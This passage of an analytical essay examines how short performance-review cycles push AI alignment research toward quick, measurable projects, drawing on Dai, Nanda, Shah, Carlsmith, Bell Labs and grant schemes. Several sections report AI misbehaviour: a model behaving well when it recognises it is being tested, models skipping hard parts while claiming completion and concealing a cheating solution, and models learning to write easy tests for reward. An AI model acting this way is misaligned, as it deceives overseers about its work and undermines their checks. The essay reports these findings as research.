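Many people in the field expect less time than that. In late 2025, Arb Research collected the dates by which AI companies' leaders said AI research might be fully automated, and they ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Someone who thinks powerful AI would quickly follow could reasonably treat such a date as a deadline, although automating AI research wouldn't necessarily make earlier alignment research useless. Hilton told Transformer that people who expect a take-off within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing", let alone starting a three-year project.

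Short forecasts also affect how much difference reviews could make. A researcher who puts the yearly risk at 30% would choose the safe project with or without reviews. One who puts it at 10% would choose the slow project without reviews, but not if reviews were half-yearly and two in a row without results led to dismissal, because that would cut the slow project's value from 4.4 to about 0.1. If reviews matter, their effect should be easiest to see among researchers who think there is still plenty of time, but nobody seems to have checked this.

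The calculation leaves out at least one reason to start slow work now. If AI can soon run most experiments, a good question or a half-finished theory might become much more valuable, because AI could do the remaining work in weeks. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected to want more Connectors for roughly this reason. A three-year project might also take only one year with that help, which would make it far less risky.

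Beliefs about how much time is left may also depend partly on incentives. One reader replied to Ngo that people rarely decide to do harm for money, and that their beliefs usually shift until the rewarded action seems harmless or even helpful. A researcher who gets good ratings for quick projects might similarly become more convinced by forecasts that little time is left. That would be very hard to detect, because the researcher would choose the same project whether the belief was sincere or convenient.

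### Short cycles without company ratings

Alignment researchers outside companies work on a similar mix of topics, which is good evidence that company ratings are not the sole cause of that mix. It is weaker evidence against short cycles in general, because researchers at universities and nonprofits often have to show results quickly too.

Fellowships are probably the most important example. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish safety research fellowships in 2026, three or four times the number of technical staff that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted in the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Those who get in have about three months to impress a possible employer, so they would take a risk by spending that time on a problem that may take years. Some organisations told MATS that they would prefer four-week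 trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

Grants can have a similar effect. A researcher with a one-year grant has to apply for more money well before the year ends, and may have only six to nine months of work to show. There don't seem to be public figures on how long alignment grants usually last, so it is hard to say how many researchers are in this position.

Some conceptual groups have struggled to win support. A member of ACS, a group in Prague, told Ngo that in 2023 its researchers had several ideas for making language models more capable. They chose not to pursue them and worked instead on the theory of agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and the member believes it might have grown if it had pursued those ideas. Decisions by funders, future employers and the researchers themselves could have caused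 these problems without any performance reviews.

University researchers face conference deadlines and fast-moving competitors. In biology, a publishable result can take a whole six-year doctorate, but AI researchers usually get results much sooner, and a rival may publish first. Many people now find even conferences slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. Researchers who care what people on Twitter think therefore get a kind of review within days.

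Tenured professors could ignore most of this, but their students still need papers to get jobs. Conceptual alignment research also had a poor reputation in universities until recently. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". That reputation may explain the lack of theory at universities as much as deadlines do.

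Companies may also influence what people outside them work on. A fellow or doctoral student who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to do the type of research Anthropic rewards, so company reviews could affect people who have never had one. Strauss and colleagues think ideas have spread this way too, with a preoccupation with existential risk shaping corporate research first and university research later. The more that parts of the field copy one another, the less we can learn about any one cause by comparing them.

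A better comparison would include researchers who face no short review cycle. MIRI came close for a while, since it was willing to keep its results private by default, which few employers with regular performance reviews would accept. ARC has also kept going for years while producing little that an outsider could score. Both did conceptual work, as we would expect if short cycles discourage it. But both were founded by people who already believed in conceptual work, so it is impossible to tell how much of their focus on it came from freedom from short cycles and how much from the founders' beliefs.

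## Whether favouring legible safety work does harm

Quick, measurable projects dominate alignment research both inside and outside the AI companies. Whether this does harm depends on what those projects achieve and what work they displace. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai argues that work on some safety problems could be worse than useless.

### Dai's argument

Dai's argument, from November 2025, has three steps:

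1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while they can see that it has unsolved safety problems.
2. Solving the problems they can see therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Problems they can't see do nothing to delay deployment, so an earlier date leaves less time to solve them.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and may even make one more likely. In this respect it would resemble work that makes AI more capable.

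Dai's examples of highly legible problems are models that help terrorists build bioweapons or say they want to cause human extinction. The illegible problems are mostly philosophical. A follow-up, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists the dangers that AI will give people powers that corrupt their values and that it will manipulate people without anyone intending it. It also lists the problem that people's moral beliefs often come from competition for status, with frightening results.

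A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose the visible problems need 300 researcher-years and the hidden ones need 200. Leaders either wait to deploy until researchers have solved the visible problems, or deploy after four years regardless.

| Researchers on visible and hidden problems | If leaders wait | If leaders deploy after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and 25 | Deployment after 4 years, with 50% of the hidden work done | All the visible work done, 50% of the hidden |
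| 100 and 25 | Deployment after 3 years, with 38% of the hidden work done | All the visible work done, 50% of the hidden |
| 50 and 50 | Deployment after 6 years, with all the hidden work done | 67% of the visible work done, all of the hidden |

Adding 25 people to the visible problems does harm only if leaders wait to deploy, because it delays work on the hidden problems by a year. Moving 25 people to the hidden problems gets those solved whether or not leaders wait. But if leaders won't wait, they deploy with a third of the visible work unfinished.

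### Whether leaders wait

Several readers doubted the first step. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

Some evidence supports Dai's view. Rohin Shah says Google DeepMind will not launch a model that does badly enough on tests for harms such as inciting violence. But those failures would embarrass the company immediately, and a less obvious danger might not delay a launch. Today's models also aren't very dangerous, as another reader noted, so we may learn little from their release about what leaders would do with a very dangerous model.

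Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced with problems that would delay deployment. That seems right, but the narrower version covers much less research. One reader applied it to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's argument. The reader expected Carlsmith to work on the written guidance for how Anthropic's models should behave, and thought the company was very unlikely to delay a model because that guidance was poor. If so, better guidance would make the models safer without speeding up their deployment.

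The second step is also less certain than it looks, because research on a visible problem doesn't always solve it. If attacks on models keep succeeding and defences keep failing, publishing those results strengthens the case for caution.

Work on visible problems can also affect the hidden ones directly. Dai mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to align current models first to learn how to align much more capable ones. Another reader thought that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and gave training with human feedback as the main example. For example, a model trained to please its raters might learn to conceal its faults from them.

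Dai's argument is therefore most convincing for problems that would actually stop a launch and whose solutions teach researchers little about anything else. Preventing a chatbot from embarrassing its owner might meet both conditions, but much of what alignment researchers do at companies probably doesn't.

### Making hidden problems visible

Dai thinks the most valuable thing to do with a hidden problem is to make leaders see it. This would be "almost as good as solving it", because leaders would then hold off on deployment until somebody did solve it. Like the rest of the argument, this advice assumes that leaders won't deploy while they know of an unsolved problem. If they deploy anyway, explaining a problem to them achieves much less than solving it.

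Dai also thinks researchers should consider moving on once a problem becomes visible, since solving it would then speed up deployment. One reader argued for nearly the opposite, on the grounds that a problem often becomes visible because experiments can finally demonstrate it, and that may be when researchers have the best chance of solving it.

By the end of the follow-up, Dai felt some hopelessness about getting everyone who matters to understand every problem on the list. It might be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't base big decisions only on the ones they can.

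Performance reviews favour work that reviewers can score, whatever problem it addresses. A striking experiment can be easy to score and also reveal a danger that leaders had missed, as the emergent misalignment experiments did. Reviews may therefore encourage such experiments, which are one type of work Dai recommends, but they are less likely to reward an essay on status and morality. A comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* suggests that alignment work at AI companies will "almost by definition" address legible problems, except when people can justify working on something else or are trying to make hidden problems visible to their colleagues.

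### The case for work that researchers can check

Neel Nanda and colleagues argue in detail for measurable research in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), mainly on the grounds that researchers easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity. After six months, it had learned little about whether they could make networks understandable.

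The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a detector built with sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar inputs better, and this was mostly false. The team's original measure had been just as easy to score as the practical tests, and a reviewer who rewarded steady improvement on that measure would have encouraged the team to continue. So measurement helped only once the team measured something relevant to its real goal.

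Nanda and colleagues call such a measure a proxy task. They consider one good if succeeding at it would make you believe you had made progress towards the real goal. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a proxy task that confirms the findings, and usually moving on if you can't find one. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, so the two-week limit is for checking the direction of the research, not for finishing it.

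Current models also have real failures that researchers can fix. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The best method for suppressing it used one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field has spent years developing, did no better.

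This work was valuable by Dai's standards, because a score of 0% would have hidden the problem from Anthropic's leaders. It was also fairly easy to score. A conceptual programme can go for years without a comparable test, as ARC's did, and its researchers may not find out during that time that they are wrong.

Nanda and colleagues accept that measurement doesn't always help. A lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that openly state their intention to lie, and still miss strategic deception. They also describe a project in which Lindsey's team spent a month or two, without a clear goal, asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The project eventually led to measurable tests, but might have gone nowhere if the team had started with those tests. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good research taste and early access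 to new models.

They also accept that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected research, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. Their advice is about what the next researcher to join interpretability should do, because they think people there already do too much research out of curiosity.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that this way of thinking steers people away from major discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Dai partly agreed with Ngo about discovery, but thought that curiosity had also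 driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, argues that when a field pursues both understanding and measured results, the results crowd out the understanding. The history of sparse autoencoders is poor evidence for this, because the team turned to practical tasks after the tool had worked less well than hoped. Before the team published its case for practical work, Nanda had told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead, which suggests he had changed his mind about what was possible as well as what was useful.

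Shah makes a broader case for practical research. He says researchers can look at what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong in the next few models, and do fairly ordinary machine-learning research to fix it. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview excerpt, gives the team's usual horizon as three months to five years. Five years would span ten half-yearly reviews, so even this practical programme includes some work that a short cycle could discourage.

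One of the team's papers shows how an experiment on current models can address a future problem. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards both steps based on the final result, the model can learn to write easy tests. The team instead rewarded each step only for how good it looked at the time, so writing easy tests earned no extra reward later. Shah explained to 80,000 Hours that this works even if the model's overseer could never have spotted the trick. That should become more useful as AI does work that people can't check.

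Shah also gave Wiblin an example of how quickly a long-term plan can go out of date. Two or three years earlier, many researchers had wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Most now prefer to remove that material, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. Shah said that a team firmly committed to the original plan would now be doing the wrong thing.

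### Looking safe and being safe

Even useful projects lose time when researchers have to make their work look good to outsiders. Shah divides the safety community's requests to companies into those that improve safety and those that ask a company to "pay costs" to signal its allegiance. Shah would refuse the second kind because it takes resources away from the first.

A company might announce, for example, that it had spent 1,000 hours examining a model. It could have spent some of those hours running tests and hiring contractors, then ignored the results and the advice. Shah also worries that this pressure makes companies less candid, because their researchers have to spend time appeasing critics instead of explaining which precautions matter.

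Wiblin objected that outsiders have to predict how a company will behave when its models become dangerous, and can only go by what it does now. Outsiders may prefer visible effort because they can grade it. Shah answered that they should judge companies on things that already matter, such as testing for misuse, reporting the results to governments and researching future risks. For the details, Shah would rather have outside auditors who can read the test questions and see how the company graded the answers, without which a score of 10 out of 12 means very little.

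Shah was replying to criticism of Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, so it suited the company to play down the importance of published details. But the argument has some support, because policy experts often told Shah that they valued technical detail in these reports, yet most had never heard of the papers that contained more of it.

A researcher preparing for a performance review can waste time in the same way, for example by spending three weeks turning a half-finished idea into a presentable result for the calibration meeting. That time is lost even if they never change projects. Shah prefers expert auditors, and expert reviewers might partly solve this problem too, because someone who knows the work well needs less presentation.

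### Why AI assistants do worse on hard-to-check work

AI assistants could change the balance between quick and slow research, but so far they seem to help much more with work that is easy to grade. In reinforcement learning, a person or program grades each attempt at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. A program can test code within seconds, but a person or another model has to grade a new argument about what alignment means, and either may be wrong. If the grader rewards poor answers that look good, the model learns to produce more of them.

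Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes the results, based mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On conceptual and writing tasks that no program could grade, the models seemed to "barely try at all". On large, loosely specified projects, they often skipped the difficult parts and said they had finished. When the researcher asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

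Asking a second model to review the work helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer too. Runs that cheated could look better than runs that didn't, even when they achieved less. In one case, the researcher had a model combine several solutions, and the model didn't mention that one of them cheated. It said so immediately when asked, but by then the researcher had wasted time on the combined version. Checks designed for particular faults solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but setting them up took human judgement.

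The researcher observed these faults but didn't measure them, and was deliberately giving the models very hard, long-running tasks. Other people reported less of this behaviour from OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The researcher saw about a 70% chance that the problems would greatly diminish within a year on similar tasks. But they thought it very likely that similar faults would persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, which is true of much conceptual alignment research.

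Carlsmith (2025), in the fifth essay of a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Type of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | One clear measure improves | Lowering how often a model cheats |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | The emergent misalignment experiments |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

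Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people can check it reliably. Much of ARC's work would therefore fall in the middle row, though ARC's reasons for expecting the mathematics to matter would not. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count as conceptual research either, since physicists could test it.

Carlsmith thinks AI will be able to automate empirical alignment research first, and that this empirical work could then help with conceptual research. Automated researchers could, for instance, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance, such as a debate between two models, helps those people find the mistakes. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to estimate how far to trust it on problems that nobody can check.

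Favouring empirical research now might be the quickest route to good conceptual research later, if AI that automates the empirical work can then help with the conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good at alignment research as top human experts without major conceptual advances first, but still expects a safe superintelligence to require conceptual work. This plan also needs enough time between automating the empirical work and building much more powerful systems. That time could be short if companies use the same AI assistants to make AI more capable.

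Shah worries less about this than Redwood Research does. Shah expects practical alignment research to closely resemble capabilities research, so an AI that speeds up one should speed up the other. Redwood Research doubts that commercial pressure will make AI good at the most confusing conceptual questions, and wants safety researchers to concentrate on those. They disagree about how much of alignment an AI could solve if it could run experiments but not judge philosophical arguments.

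*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that AI should do a growing share of safety research but that people can't rely on an "AI scientist" to solve the whole problem. Dai has some hope that AI advisers will eventually explain hidden problems to leaders, but they would need to be good at philosophy. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether that ability will lag dangerously behind AI's skill at coding, mathematics and science.

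### What happens to the time saved

Faster experiments could give researchers more time for slow work, but only if reviewers don't expect more experiments. Suppose a presentable experiment used to take five of the six months between reviews, and AI reduces this to one month. If reviewers still expect one experiment, the researcher has five months for slow work instead of one. If they now expect five, the researcher has one month, as before.

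Under stack ranking, the standard can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Each researcher who uses the spare time for another experiment lowers the rank of colleagues who don't, which gives them a reason to do the same. A company that rates people against a fixed standard could avoid this, although managers might raise the standard once they saw how much everyone was producing.

AI could also make quick projects more attractive even without reviews. In the two-researcher example, the safe project was worth 4.8 to the company and the slow one 6.0 if nobody faced dismissal. If AI doubled the number of safe results but didn't help the slow project, the safe one would be worth 9.6. But this assumes that the company still needs the researcher to get those results. If AI agents could do the safe project unsupervised, the researcher would add more by working on the slow one.

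Redwood Research's experience suggests that agents still need a lot of supervision, so checking their work might take up the time saved on running experiments. Polished reports would also make it harder for managers in calibration meetings to judge results. If a model can make a weak result look convincing to another model that has examined the work, it can probably do the same to someone who hears a two-minute summary.

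There seems to be no published evidence on how alignment researchers use the time that AI saves them, or on whether companies now expect more from them at each review. The nearest evidence is about what teams choose to do. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that Google DeepMind's safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production". They describe this as a response to the current stage of AI development, and it could be the right response. But the shift suggests that better AI tools haven't obviously revived slow conceptual work at one leading company.

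Other organisations may do some of the neglected research. In an interview with Reed recorded in June 2026, the founder of Resolution, a new nonprofit, said that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence and that nobody has a strong argument that those plans will work. Resolution is pursuing several neglected lines of research instead.

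## Review designs that protect slow research

A nonprofit like Resolution can take up research that the big companies neglect, but the companies could also protect more of it themselves. They could keep performance reviews and change when a review affects pay, what work it covers or who does the judging. Bell Labs, a well-known precedent, ranked its researchers every year and still supported projects that took much longer.

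### How Bell Labs ranked its researchers

Bell Telephone Laboratories did research and development for AT&T's American telephone monopoly until 1984. Its scientists invented the transistor, and several won Nobel Prizes. *Memories* (Noll, 2015) describes how the laboratory judged its staff in the 1960s, when Noll worked there. Each year, researchers gave their department head a list of their accomplishments. The department heads in a division then met and tried to rank everyone, with a good deal of argument. Their director settled the final order and divided it into eight bands. Someone who ranked high but earned little got a large raise, which closed part of the gap between rank and pay.

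Van Atta, Decker and Wilson (1971), in *Professional Personnel Policies and Practices of R&D Organizations*, found much the same system when they visited Bell Labs for a survey of American laboratories. They add that managers ranked people within four age groups, so a new graduate didn't have to compete with a 25-year veteran.

Chu remembers being encouraged to take on slow projects under this system, even though it was stack ranking, with something very like a calibration meeting, and ought to have discouraged them. In *Steven Chu*, a short autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, he writes that when he arrived in 1978, his department head told him to spend six months in the library and talking to people before choosing a project. At a performance review a year later, the same manager chided him not to be content with anything less than "starting a new field".

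Chu then tried to measure the light from positronium, an atom that destroys itself in about 140 billionths of a second. Other researchers had already published 12 attempts. After Chu had spent two years without results, his managers strongly suggested that he give up. He carried on, and he and a colleague eventually got a signal. But managers at Bell Labs had stopped Art Ashkin's work on trapping atoms with light about four years before Chu began discussing it with him. Chu realised that the atoms had to be very cold before light could trap them, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1997 for the work that followed.

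Several features probably made the annual ranking less harmful than it sounds. Internal memoranda counted alongside papers and patents, so researchers on slow projects could still have something to list. Noll says that researchers who produced nothing faced a transfer or a new assignment, and he doesn't mention dismissal. Researchers needed to convince only a department head before starting a project. Funding was also secure. Research cost about 0.3% of the telephone system's revenue, and Noll credits the monopoly with making a long view possible. An AI company could copy all of these features except the secure funding that came with the monopoly.

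Noll also thinks the freedom was partly an impression, which managers were good at creating. They hired people whose interests already matched the laboratory's, and they stopped whole lines of research, including a study of pigeons and intelligence, after years without significant results. Neither memoir can show how many researchers dropped a slow idea because a review was coming. Bell Labs is still a good counterexample to the claim that frequent ranking always drives out slow research.

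### A lenient review, then a strict one

The Howard Hughes appointments are the best-studied version of this design. When a project starts at an AI company, the head of research could set the date of its serious review and promise that earlier ratings won't be used to cut the researcher's pay or dismiss them. This would protect projects that look like failures in their first year or two. The promise has to cover most of the project, as the two-researcher example showed.

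The strict review matters too, because managers find it hard to dismiss staff. At nearly every laboratory that Van Atta and colleagues visited, supervisors regretted not removing unsatisfactory staff while budgets were growing. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, had forced a decision by hiring scientists for limited terms of up to six years in total, after which they had to win a longer-term post or leave. For permanent posts, it also asked scientists elsewhere to assess the candidate's work. About 155 of its 450 scientific staff held permanent posts. The survey didn't measure whether these policies improved Brookhaven's research.

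Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *NIH Peer Review*, propose ten-year grants with a review after five years and a chance of renewal. They doubt that the NIH's existing Pioneer Award does enough. It lasts five years but can't be renewed, so winners know they will soon have to compete for ordinary grants again.

Five years may be too long in AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA had planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that ARIA did so because AI had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities would soon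 arrive without ARIA's money.

Dalrymple says he hadn't realised that stopping was an option until a colleague suggested it. The decision then took little more than a conversation and a call with the chief executive. It probably helped that ARIA hadn't yet chosen a team for the main work, although it had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. A company could make stopping easier by promising researchers that if they end a project because its assumptions have failed, they can use the rest of the grace period for another project.

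### A few chosen works

Reviewers could also ask for a researcher's best two pieces of work from the past three years, instead of everything from the past six months. The researcher would choose the two pieces, and people who had time to read them would judge them. This should reduce the pressure to produce many small results.

Britain's Research Assessment Exercise, a periodic evaluation of university research, let researchers choose what to submit, but they may not have submitted the work they most admired. Digital Science's *Evidence for Excellence* (2014) suggests that researchers have one idea of excellence based on what counts as an achievement in their field and another based on what they believe will influence busy reviewers. Times Higher Education's *Research assessment exercise* (2000) reports a study that found the exercise encouraged more but shorter articles at the expense of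 rarer, more important ones.

If each half-yearly review covered the past three years of work, one big result would count at six reviews instead of one. But an ordinary benchmark paper would also count six times, and a researcher could write several of those in the time one big result takes. The longer window therefore helps slow projects only if reviewers rate an outstanding result far above a good one. Reviewers would also need more time to read the work closely enough to tell the difference.

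### Funding people instead of projects

A researcher funded for a single project can't easily balance a risky idea with a safe one. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), the sociologist James Evans suggests funding investigators, or whole groups as Bell Labs did, so that they can spread their risk across projects as a venture capitalist does. Carl Bergstrom, whose model of risk aversion appeared earlier, told Musser in *Risky Business* (2026) that funders should let people follow their interests and judge the work afterwards.

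Katalin Karikó's research on messenger RNA, which later made some Covid-19 vaccines possible, shows why protecting slow research might matter. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) describes how she submitted more than 20 grant applications, repeatedly failed to get money for the idea and lost her faculty position. Her colleague Drew Weissman paid for some of their early joint work from a grant for something else.

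Researchers at the California Institute of Technology could send the vice provost a short grant proposal and get a decision within days. The grants ranged from $25,000 to $250,000 a year for two years, long enough to find out whether an idea deserved a full application. An AI company could do something similar by giving each alignment researcher computing power to use without asking anyone.

Funding people still requires someone to choose them, and Franzoni and colleagues warn that local schemes can encourage favouritism. Karikó had few publications and no record of winning grants, so a scheme that picked people by reputation would probably have rejected her too. Funding people could also protect work that should be stopped. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, told Inside Science that scientists may choose cautious experiments for good scientific reasons, in which case changing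 their funding wouldn't help.

### Advice that doesn't affect pay

Slow projects need criticism as much as quick ones do, but researchers may hide a project's problems from anyone who sets their pay. A company could ask experts from outside the team to discuss each project with its researchers every month or two, and keep those discussions out of the calibration meeting. The manager would set pay separately, perhaps once a year.

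Separating feedback from pay decisions is an old idea. Meyer, Kay and French (1981), in *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal*, a reprint of a 1965 article, complained that everybody talked about performance appraisal but nobody had tested it scientifically, and set out to test it at General Electric. Chevron Research had adopted a version of the split by 1971, when Van Atta and colleagues visited, using written appraisals to help people see their strengths and weaknesses and a separate ranking to set their pay.

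Practitioners disagree about whether separating feedback from pay works. HR Dive quotes one consultant who thinks employees listen better when money isn't part of the conversation, and a researcher who thinks they will just "wait for the other shoe to drop". The separation is also hard to maintain if the same manager hears the criticism and later sets the rating. That is a good reason to use outside experts, though they would have to give up some of their own research time.

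The UK AI Security Institute used a similar arrangement to choose projects for the Alignment Project, its fund for alignment research. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the proposals. There doesn't seem to be any evidence on whether this detailed help led applicants to propose bolder research.

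### Staff and computing power set aside

Reserving resources for long projects is meant to stop urgent work from using them up. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team such a reserve, but the promise was vague. A better promise would specify how many chip-hours the team gets each quarter and name someone outside the product teams to decide how to use them.

The reserve's manager also has to be willing to take risks. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme officers fund high-risk ideas without outside review. According to Franzoni and colleagues, the officers routinely used only a small part of the money available, even though some of the projects they funded had transformative results. Either they disliked risk or they saw no reward for taking it. A company with a reserve might have to judge that manager partly on whether they spend it on projects that could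 fail.

Bell Labs in effect reserved about 6% of its staff for research by keeping them in a separate division. Protected researchers can drift away from the problem they are supposed to solve, and Noll admits he is "hard pressed" to name any discovery in computer music that was useful to the telephone system. But drift in research cost little compared with a bad development project. Bell Labs spent more than $500 million on the Picturephone, a video telephone that a powerful executive backed but consumers didn't want.

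One way to limit both problems is to pay in stages, with a small sum first and more if the project meets its milestones. Franzoni and colleagues think this suits research that is cheap to start and can make substantial progress quickly. Conceptual alignment work like ARC's is cheap to start but often can't make substantial progress quickly. Its researchers could instead write down in advance what would persuade them to give up.

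### Large rewards for rare successes

A company could also raise the reward for an outstanding result, however long it took, and be lenient about honest failures. Its leaders would set the reward, and experts outside the team would decide whether a failed project had been a serious attempt.

Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious inventions, offered enormous payouts for breakthroughs and gave bonuses to teams whose projects were cancelled, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Team Playing It Too Safe?* (2024). A bonus for cancellation gives people a reason to admit that a project is failing, which may be the best remedy for weak programmes that never end. It could also tempt them to start projects they expect to fail. Jeroen Swinkels, an economist who co-wrote *Initiative*, cites Google X as an example that fits the theory, but the Kellogg article doesn't compare it with a laboratory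 that paid people differently.

Prizes are a cheaper way to reward success, because the funder pays only when somebody succeeds. But as Franzoni and colleagues point out, researchers then bear all the risk. A prize for solving a hard alignment problem would mostly attract people who already had money or were overconfident.

Funders can also say they welcome failure and still avoid it. Bergstrom told Musser about a document in which the European Research Council boasted of major advances in 80% of the projects in a scheme for high-risk research. Either the projects weren't very risky or the council used a loose definition of a major advance.

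### Moving slow work elsewhere

Companies can also fund slow research at other organisations, where their own performance ratings don't apply. The Alignment Project is probably the clearest current example. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Total funding was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

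Much of the work is theoretical. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses and has as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Projects like these might struggle in a company's half-yearly review.

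But grants also end, and the institute doesn't seem to have published how long these last. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had started a three-year project on a shorter grant would have had to look for money elsewhere.

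Government programmes can also shift towards quick results. ARIA's £59 million programme began with a call for theorists to work out the mathematics of describing the world and specifying safe behaviour. Its latest call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is for secure software with machine-checked proofs, to be built by teams working in eight-week sprints. This may well be the right choice, since AI has made such proofs much easier to produce, but a theorist who left a company to escape six-month reviews could end up with a shorter cycle.

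Outside groups lack some of what makes company research valuable, such as early access to new models. The Alignment Project partly makes up for this by offering computing power. Companies might also find it easier to ignore results their own staff didn't produce.

### A trial that a company could run

A company could test whether its review cycle matters by randomly assigning researchers to different cycles. Azoulay and colleagues recommend similar trials for the NIH, in which some review panels would follow new rules and the others would keep the old ones.

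At an AI company, the trial might work as follows:

1. The company pairs up alignment teams with similar seniority, subjects and past results.
2. A coin toss in each pair puts one team on half-yearly reviews and the other on a review every two years.
3. Both teams get the same expert feedback, computing power and average pay. Only the date on which results affect pay and job security differs.
4. After three months, outsiders read every researcher's plans, without names, and estimate how long each project will take to produce a result and how likely it is to fail.
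5. After three years, and again after five, outsiders judge the work itself without knowing which group produced it.

Assigning whole teams, rather than individuals, to a long or short review cycle avoids the risk that someone on the long cycle will leave all the quick tasks to a colleague on the short one. Each cycle also needs its own bonus pool, so that slow and quick projects don't compete in one ranking.

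The judges should not know which group produced each piece of work, but a long, ambitious paper might reveal it. The company could ask them to guess, and if they were usually right, it would have to treat their verdicts with caution. The judges should also see notes from abandoned projects, since a longer cycle might produce useful failures. And the company should count people who leave as members of their original group. Otherwise, a short cycle that drove out everyone with a slow project could look successful because only the productive people remained.

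The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose 30% of researchers on the short cycle choose a slow project. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who do so on the short and long cycles, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard:

| Share choosing slow projects on the long cycle | Researchers needed in each group |
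|---|---|
| 40% | about 350 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 60% | about 40 |

Assigning teams instead of individuals would raise these numbers, because teammates tend to make similar choices. Olson counts only a few hundred safety staff across four of the leading companies. One company could therefore detect only a very large effect among its safety staff, unless it joined with other companies or included researchers who work on other subjects.

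Researchers would also have to believe the promise of a longer cycle, and some Howard Hughes investigators may not have believed theirs at first. People who expect the old system to return in two years may not change their plans. The company could write the longer cycle into researchers' contracts and let it run past the end of the trial.

Azoulay and colleagues defend randomised trials against the objection that they gamble with researchers' careers. They argue that every funding system already does this, because all of them rely on imperfect judgements, and that a trial at least shows which system works better. They also think it matters more that a funder chooses its measures of success beforehand than which measures it chooses. In this trial, the most important measure might be the outsiders' estimates after three months. If the two groups had chosen equally slow and risky projects by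 then, the company could look for another explanation without waiting five years.
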